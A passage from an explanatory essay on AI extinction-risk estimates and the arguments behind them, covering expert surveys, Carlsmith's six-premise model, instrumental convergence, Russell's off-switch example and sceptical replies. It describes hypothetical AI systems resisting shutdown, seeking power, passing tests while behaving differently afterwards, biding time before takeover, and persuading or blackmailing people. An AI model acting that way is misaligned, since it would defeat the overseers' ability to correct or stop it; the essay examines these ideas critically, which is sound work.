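| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasters in the tournament, in Saeri and colleagues | AI causes extinction | This century | Roughly 3% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
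| 272 experts, late 2025, in Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

The tournament's figure is lower than the AI researchers' figures partly because it covers only extinction, not disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion the two groups still disagreed widely, mainly because they expected different things in the distant future, and events in the next few years were unlikely to show who was right.

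The summit's median is the highest in the table, but it is hard to interpret. People who think the risk is one in a thousand rarely make a career of reducing it, so a poll of those who do will produce high estimates whether or not the risk is high. The question also didn't mention AI, so some of the 25 percent may come from nuclear war or pandemics. The attendees didn't all mean the same thing by disempowerment, either. One put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad.

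Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Their panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. An event could easily count as a catastrophe without threatening civilization, because $100 billion in losses is enough and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Grace's, though they sound far more alarming. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

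The panel's ranking may be more useful than its probabilities. The panel put dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, at 21.5 percent, and competition between companies or states that rush out unsafe systems at 16.6 percent. When the experts assumed that people would take practical precautions, dangerous capabilities stayed above 10 percent but competition fell below 10 percent, so the panel apparently thought that competition would be easier to fix.

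The same experts said that the developers of general-purpose AI, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them, were most responsible for dealing with these risks. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, where the people who could prevent a harm are not the ones who would suffer most from it. This is a good reason not to rely on developers' intentions when the danger is fraud or unemployment, but a weaker one when the danger is extinction, because the developers would die too.

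Medians also leave out the people who decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

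### Estimates from inside the companies

Researchers at the leading companies can see models that outsiders can't, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In them, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high.

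*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon. A constant 10 percent chance of extinction per decade would leave about a 50 percent chance of surviving 65 years. The risk surely won't stay constant, but someone who says 10 percent and someone who says 50 percent may still agree if they have different periods in mind. The same article cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That figure is partly a warning about what happens if nobody acts, so it can't be compared with the others as a plain forecast.

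Older estimates have similar problems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a list of estimates of *p(doom)*, the field's slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI. The list gives 50 percent for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's judgments, and 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei. But Amodei was estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which doesn't have to mean extinction, and he included misuse by people and states.

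Few of these people speak for their colleagues. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Still, if Hubinger and Nanda are sincere, their views are hard to reconcile with the builders' argument. Both want a good outcome but give at least a one-in-ten chance of the worst one, so they must doubt one of the argument's other premises. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduces the risk.

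### Do worried researchers answer more often?

About 85 percent of the researchers Grace invited in 2023 never replied, and about 90 percent in 2024. If worried people were more likely to take part, her medians would be too high. In the FAQ, she defends her own work and gives several reasons to think that this had little effect in 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics can have left when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm.

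Some researchers also refuse to take part because they dislike such surveys. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that they might account for 10 percent of those who didn't respond. Of every 100 researchers invited, 85 didn't respond, so eight or nine would have refused for this reason. Suppose they would all have answered zero, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents. The median for all 100 would then equal the 45th percentile of the answers Grace received, which was also 5 percent. A boycott of that size wouldn't have changed her result, but a much larger one could have, and the poll is too small to rule that out.

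The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but women, who made up about a tenth of the researchers, responded two-thirds as often as average. Women also expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded less often too, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have lowered the survey's estimate.

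Other biases come from who counts as an expert. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since sceptics are less likely to choose the field. Portfolio reports that Grace's sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues she used.

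Expertise in building AI also differs from expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Giving more weight to safety specialists would introduce a selection bias, since many of them entered the field because they were already worried. The ideal judge would know the arguments well and have had no opinion before hearing them, but few such people exist.

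### How much does the wording matter?

Experts' answers depend on wording, much as the public's do. Experts given one version of the 2023 question, about catastrophe from human inability to control AI, gave a median probability of 10 percent. Those given another version, about catastrophe from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control, gave a median of 5 percent. Grace assigned the versions to different people at random, so no individual was inconsistent, but as a group the experts committed the same conjunction fallacy as the Americans in YouGov's poll.

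The dates they gave are even less consistent. In the 2024 edition, researchers saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When Grace asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, not 56 years apart.

The most extreme example in the FAQ comes from Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave a group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers as "1 in X". The group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers reacted the same way, their 5 percent might really mean a tiny probability.

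Grace doubts this, because someone who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. If reflection exposed the mistake, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should also give lower figures than those who haven't, but their figures are similar or slightly higher. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has observed the effect again, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable. She is probably right that few researchers who write 5 percent mean one in a million, but people whose estimates fall that far after a mention of lightning can't have had a firm belief to begin with.

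### Can a probability mean anything without past cases?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of predictions of AI doom, argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI lack two kinds of support. The first is a *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. An insurer can say that a house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year after counting fires in many similar houses. The second is a calculation based on tests of separate parts. An engineer with a new rocket has no launches to count, but she can test the valves and pumps separately and calculate how often the rocket would fail.

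Base rates do little to settle the disagreement, because the rate depends on which comparison people choose. Comparing AI with earlier technologies gives a figure near zero, since none of them ended civilization, while comparing it with the arrival of a more intelligent species gives a much higher one, since humans have driven many species extinct. Nobody has shown that either comparison is right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead multiplied the probabilities of successive steps towards catastrophe, as an engineer might, but he had to estimate each probability by judgment.

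Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom can't be tested. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they resemble religious arguments. Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 percent illustrates the problem. If we are all still here in ten years, that won't prove him wrong, because his estimate makes survival the likelier outcome, and if we aren't, nobody will be left to check it.

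Researchers can at least test forecasters on nearer events. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys the best attempt its writers know of, because the institute asks for specific predictions and measures their accuracy over time. Experts can disagree widely even on such questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance, and another quarter gave 30 percent. A good record on questions like this would be some reason to trust a forecaster, but predicting what AI will do with power is a different task from predicting when it will prove a theorem.

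As with public polls, collecting more answers doesn't help much if everyone has read the same arguments. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's extinction question. The typical answer matched the surveyed researchers' latest median, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because language models learn from what people write, including about AI risk.

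Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough and that people should respond to them with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. But she argues they are still worth having. Many people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show this is false. She also points out that policy depends on guesses whether or not anyone writes them down. A minister who allows a company to train a more powerful model has in effect judged the risk acceptable, even if he refuses to put a number on it.

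Both of Grace's points seem right, so both sides of the dispute need further argument. Someone who claims that AI *will not* end civilization is more confident than most of the researchers she surveyed, and needs an argument that those researchers have missed. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can't rely on the survey, because the respondents were mostly guessing, and has to explain how the catastrophe would happen.

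## How could AI end civilization if nobody wants it to?

The usual answer is that builders could give a very capable AI system a slightly wrong goal, and the system could then resist correction because being corrected would stop it from achieving that goal. This requires no malice from the builders or the machine. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on the argument since the 1950s. It gives better support for the claim that a capable machine might seek power than for the claim that builders would end up making and using such a machine.

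### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, gave an early version of the first step. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

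Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

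The filmmaker James Barrat complains that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition. They also leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat writes that Good's longtime assistant said Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

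Good's definition doesn't guarantee the explosion he thought would "unquestionably" happen. If each new machine improves on the last by only half as much as the one before, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. If each improvement is at least as big as the one before, the total has no limit. Later versions of the argument mostly don't depend on an explosion, only on machines becoming much more capable than people, however gradually.

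### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A *final goal* is what an agent ultimately aims at, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. Bostrom therefore argues against relying on a machine clever enough to outwit everybody to also be wise enough to see that filling the world with paper clips is pointless. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

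*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program that plays chess to lose. If its designers make it more intelligent, it gets better at losing. It doesn't conclude that it should try to win, or that it should give up chess and reduce poverty.

The thesis is only about what is possible, though, so it removes a guarantee of safety without showing that bad goals are likely. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and decent goals could still tend to go together in the machines people build. A system trained on the writings of billions of people, most of whom disapprove of murder, won't be a random pick from all possible minds.

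Pinker accepts that intelligence and goals are separate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and he concludes that a superintelligent robot would have no reason to enslave anybody. He is probably also right that the robot would understand what its owners meant. But a con man understands what his victims want and uses that understanding to rob them. A machine whose training had given it some other goal could likewise know that its owners would object and still pursue it.

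### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

Even a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. He chose chess as his example because it seems so innocent.

A robot whose only goal is to win chess games, and which can predict the effects of its actions, would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", as Omohundro put it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because once off, it would win no more games. It would also have a reason to get more computing power, even from other people's machines, because that would improve its play. And it would have a reason to protect its goal, because if someone changed that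 goal to winning at draughts, it would neglect chess.

Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals would pursue similar instrumental ones. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists five such instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. An oil company and a hospital have different purposes, but both need money, skilled staff and reliable electricity.

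Omohundro's own version relies on an idealised view of rationality. He notes that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. He argues that a system that examined itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single score. Real AI systems may never be that consistent, so Carlsmith drops this assumption and requires only that a system make plans using a reasonably accurate picture of the world, including what it could do with power over people.

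He also notes that a misaligned system doesn't necessarily seek power. A system that runs an electricity grid might have a faulty goal that leaves one town dark during storms. This is misaligned and may cost lives, but the system isn't seeking power unless it also does something like hacking into more computers or blocking the engineers who come to fix it. He cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek as a small sign that power-seeking can arise without anyone programming it. In the game, OpenAI's programs learned to seize blocks and ramps, although their reward depended only on who saw whom.

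### Does the machine need a wish to dominate?

Pinker and LeCun think people who argue this way mistake a human trait for a feature of intelligence. Pinker argues that our reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive. He says no law of complex systems requires a machine to have the same desire. LeCun and Zador wrote in "Don't Fear the Terminator" that intelligence doesn't create a drive for domination any more than horns do. In the 2019 debate that followed, LeCun cited orangutans as evidence because they are clever but live mostly alone and don't try to rule one another.

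Russell's coffee robot was meant to show that a machine could resist being switched off without having emotions or a survival instinct. Suppose that delivering the coffee scores 1, failing scores 0, and there is some probability *p* that a person switches the robot off on the way. If the robot ignores that person, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person first without losing any points, its expected score is 1. So whenever *p* is above zero, the plan with the highest expected score includes disabling the person.

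The same arithmetic partly supports LeCun's answer about safeguards. If disabling a person costs the robot *k* points, that plan scores 1 − *k*, and the robot does better to leave people alone whenever *k* is bigger than *p*. A large enough penalty therefore solves the problem Russell described, but it does nothing about plans that carry no penalty, such as hiding the off switch. Zador unintentionally gave an example of such a plan when he argued that a sufficiently powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its switch. Russell pointed out that his field is also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

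LeCun also answered that the robot's reason for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of tasks with a clear end, but not of open-ended ones, such as keeping a company's warehouses stocked or making money on the stock market.

His best argument was that people can correct an objective when problems emerge, as Facebook had done some years earlier when it stopped trying to maximise clicks. Russell thought the same story supported his own side, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. He added that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming decades ago and still outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them.

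By the end, LeCun had narrowed the disagreement to whether people could accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective they couldn't change. He thought the risk was low. Omohundro's argument that a capable system would have an incentive to stop people from changing its goals is a reason to worry. LeCun also observed that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. That was reassuring then, but it is less so now that companies sell agents, some of which have broken into other people's computers. Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

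Russell didn't think catastrophe was inevitable either. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence of it. If someone reached for the off switch, that would be evidence that the machine had got something wrong, so it would have a reason to let them switch it off.

### Carlsmith's six premises

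In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith stated the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Builders can afford to make systems that beat the best people at tasks which bring power, make plans, and understand what power over people would get them. | 65% | 65% |
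| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
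| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. The relevant figure here is the one after premise 5, because lasting disempowerment already counts as an AI catastrophe, but it is almost the same as the final figure. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for each premise.

Small changes of opinion can produce a revision like this. If premises 3 and 5 go from 40 to 60 percent and the others stay the same, the total rises to 11.6 percent. Progress in AI alone has a smaller effect. Someone who is now certain of premise 1 but accepts Carlsmith's other figures gets only 7.9 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate depended partly on his mood.

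So the arithmetic helps show where people disagree, but it can't establish how big the risk is. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has to say which premise deserves a much lower number, and Pinker, LeCun and a regulator might each choose a different one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument further by separating the claim that AI systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that they will seek power to achieve them. This is useful because a system could have a misaligned goal without ever seeking power.

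### Why would anyone deploy such a system?

The builders' argument is strongest here, and Carlsmith takes it seriously. He writes that if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see endless crashes. Few people would buy a household robot that killed cats. Safety failures are expensive even for companies that survive them, and he cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. The people who decide whether to release a dangerous AI system also have a strong personal reason for caution, since it might kill them and their families.

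He answers that the dangerous systems would be the ones that seem fine. Nobody would deploy an AI system that misbehaved in every test, so the systems in use would be those that had passed. Some might have passed because the tests never put them in a situation where they would seek power. Others might behave well only during tests.

Software can evolve to behave differently during a test without anything we would call cunning. Carlsmith quotes an account of Charles Ofria, who studied computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. To keep them from copying themselves faster, Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying in the test environment, so they survived and resumed copying outside it. When he disguised the test, they evolved to hold back only some of the time, and some still passed. Pinker's joke is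 about people who hand over control without testing, but Ofria did test, and his testing selected for programs that could pass.

Builders may also go ahead when they know there is some danger. A company might judge that its own system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and that the benefits justify the risk. If a hundred companies each take the same risk with a different system, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Carlsmith adds that people have often accepted a risk of death for power, glory, an ideology or a scientific discovery, so we can't assume that fear for their own lives would stop every builder.

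Reckless deployment is not certain. Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of only 40 percent, partly because he expected that ordinary testing would reveal many problems and that companies would have strong reasons to fix them.

### How could software overpower people?

Pinker objects that an AI system without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat". It would need factories, power stations and robots, and people would have to hand these over. Carlsmith replies that people will hand over a lot of them anyway, because automation is useful. A system could also earn or steal money, pay people to do things for it, persuade them that its cause was good, or blackmail them. Copies of one system might cooperate more easily than rival human groups do. He thinks a system could gain much of its power peacefully, since many people will want it to keep running if it provides valuable services.

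A misaligned AI with long-term aims might also wait before trying to seize power. Behaving well for years while people come to depend on it would be less risky than making an attempt in its first week. This answers the objection that we would notice a rebellion and stop it, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a misaligned system that was waiting would look the same as a harmless one for a long time.

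Pinker's objection still has force against premise 5. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from the end of human control. Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to come first and thought they would probably lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. He gave people a 60 percent chance of avoiding permanent defeat even if premise 4 came true.

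### Do six steps multiply to almost nothing?

Sceptics often say that an argument with many steps can't be likely. Six steps with a 50 percent chance each have a combined chance of 1.6 percent, and splitting them into twelve would make the total even smaller. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, because his scenario strikes him as a very specific way for things to go, and he suspects that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong.

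But multiplying like this is only correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose each of the six steps looks like a coin toss on its own, but each later step has an 80 percent chance once the steps before it have happened. The total is then 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16 percent, rather than 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. The steps towards an AI catastrophe are probably related in this way. If companies knowingly deploy risky systems, for example, they are also likely to respond badly to the first accidents. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may give the later ones probabilities that are too low.

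The conclusion can also be true when some of the premises are false. A misaligned system might escape from a laboratory before anyone deploys it, or somebody might build one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5 percent as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two. His figure leaves out misuse and other routes. Three routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a total chance of 5 to 15 percent, depending on how often they would occur together.

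The objection also applies to optimists. The builders' argument has six premises, and if each were independent and 90 percent likely, the chance that all six are true would be 53 percent. Its defenders would rightly reply that the premises are not independent, because some support others. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to refute either side. It is more useful to ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

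### The claim that present methods would almost certainly fail

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares go much further than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. They want to stop such work worldwide.

Yudkowsky and Soares start by comparing AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Evolution gave them a taste for sweet food because sugar was a good source of energy, but their descendants became clever enough to invent sweeteners with no energy in them, and contraception. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce systems that do well in training but have strange goals, which would become obvious only when the systems had the power to achieve them. The best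 way to achieve those goals probably wouldn't involve human beings. They think we would lose a fight with such systems for much the same reason that an amateur loses to a chess program, even though nobody can say in advance which move will beat him.

They also think that we get only one attempt. Engineers can practise on weak systems that couldn't take over if they tried, but their methods must then work on the first system that could. Similarly, a space agency can't send a mechanic to repair a probe after launch.

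The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a review he posted soon after publication, objected that the comparison with evolution is too weak to support such a confident conclusion. Evolution had no aims and nobody checking its results, whereas AI builders can choose the training data, examine the results and change the training when they see something they dislike. He also argued that a system with imperfect goals wouldn't necessarily want to take over, because training could leave it with a strong aversion to deceiving or harming people as well as some odd preferences.

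MacAskill criticised the book for relying on a sudden jump in AI's ability, as did Clara Collier in her review for the magazine *Asterisk*. If AI improves gradually, builders can learn from systems that are dangerous enough to cause trouble but too weak to overpower people, and they can use trusted systems to help supervise the next ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress includes a first system that could do so, and that this system will face a situation no earlier one did.

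They are right about that, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. Every new airliner also has a first flight with passengers, and it usually lands safely because it resembles earlier planes and has passed tests that predict how it will fly. An important difference is that an AI system, unlike a wing, may be able to tell a test from real use. How much that matters depends on how well builders can control what a system learns to pursue, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports its answer mostly with analogies.

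## What are the strongest reasons to think that it will not happen?

The strongest reasons are that even a very capable AI system would need machines, money and human help to act on a large scale, and that people tend to hand these over slowly. Neither reason depends on the builders being good or careful. Some critics also doubt that present methods can produce a dangerous system, although the events of 2026 have weakened parts of that case. Others say that the fear is good for business, or that it draws attention away from harms AI already does, but the fear could still be justified even if both claims are true.

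### Intelligence without resources

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to assigning probabilities to doom, make a more careful version of Pinker's "brain in a vat" argument. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes a system's capability from its *power*, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, a clever machine without tools has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they want to stop capable systems from acquiring power.

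They also think a hostile system would face people who have AI of their own. They argue that few real tasks are like chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. Election results, for example, depend so much on chance that even a perfect forecaster might barely beat a well-trained team. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

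The prediction about persuasion matters more, because an AI system that can't act physically would have to persuade people to act for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that come close to testing this prediction. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the human experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI was also roughly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

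Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly. The result therefore doesn't strictly refute their prediction, but the prediction now looks less likely to hold. The AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly, and coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. So speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought irrelevant to most tasks, mattered for this one.

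The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast progress, agrees that chance limits how well anyone can predict an election. But it sees no reason for that limit to be exactly where the best people are now. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group points out that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have set it at the level of professional pundits. In 2010 they would have set it at the level of the best individual forecasters, and in 2020 at the level of teams of those forecasters.

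Even a brilliant system would have to learn many things by experiment, and experiments take time. A drug trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however clever the scientist. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people, so each round of tests could be only slightly riskier than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever an AI would have to experiment on people, as in medicine or economic policy.

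The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data the machines needed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years watching how people and objects move. Still, future systems may need less data than today's, and they may run more of the experiments themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, Nvidia software that takes robots through repeated physical experiments without a person directing each one. He calls it crude. Better versions could run many experiments at once, but they couldn't shorten a five-year trial.

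The argument from resources is strongest against extinction. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they concluded that such threats can't be ruled out, but that anyone who tried to carry them out would have to overcome significant constraints. These constraints do much less to prevent disempowerment, which requires no weapon or secret laboratory if people hand over control gradually.

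The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, adds that people could fight a hostile AI with other AIs of similar strength. This would help a great deal if those AIs stayed on our side, but people disagree about whether builders can ensure that. He also expects any AI powerful enough to threaten us to be intelligent enough to value us, but under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee such values.

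### AI as a normal technology

If the danger depends on what people hand over, how fast they hand it over matters. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a *normal technology*, like electricity and the internet. It may transform society, but they expect this to take decades and people to stay in control. A new method has to become a useful product, then people have to adopt it, and then companies, laws and habits have to change around it.

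Electricity barely showed in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much. Generative AI seems to have spread faster, since 40 percent of American adults were using it by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely, and total use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

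People are slower still to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

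Narayanan and Kapoor think people's caution about giving AI more responsibility also protects us from catastrophe. If a robot stole paper clips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone considered letting it run a factory. People can also limit what a system may access, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, none of which requires the system to have good goals. A deceptive system might pass the early tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem that AI can help people solve.

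The AI Futures Project thinks people who expect AI to spread slowly are looking at the most careful users, when the least careful ones determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and many started without any decision by their hospital. When Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, began calling itself "MechaHitler", the company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

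A more serious objection is that AI companies adopt their own systems immediately. The AI Futures Project expects them to use AI to build better AI, which could produce a system far more capable than people before most of the economy had adopted an earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would be so dangerous, because they think the risks come mostly from deploying AI, not developing it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against their view, since the agents responsible were in a testing environment and no customer had adopted them.

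The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary defences would work. Spam filters and access controls stop most criminals, but the AI Futures Project compares a superintelligence to a hostile intelligence service, which would find another way in. Spy agencies have good computer security and still worry about their own staff's loyalty. If the comparison is right, limits on access are useful against systems roughly as capable as people but may fail against much more capable ones.

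Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects that uncertainty is no reason to act as if we were safe, and points out that in early 2020 many people considered a global pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The asteroid example supports the AI Futures Project more than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because astronomers took a 2 percent chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

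Narayanan and Kapoor's claims also have limits. They leave out military AI, and they say they don't know what will come after the period they describe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their answer is *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Slow adoption gives institutions time to build resilience, but Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the American government has done little to build it.

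### Will present methods get there?

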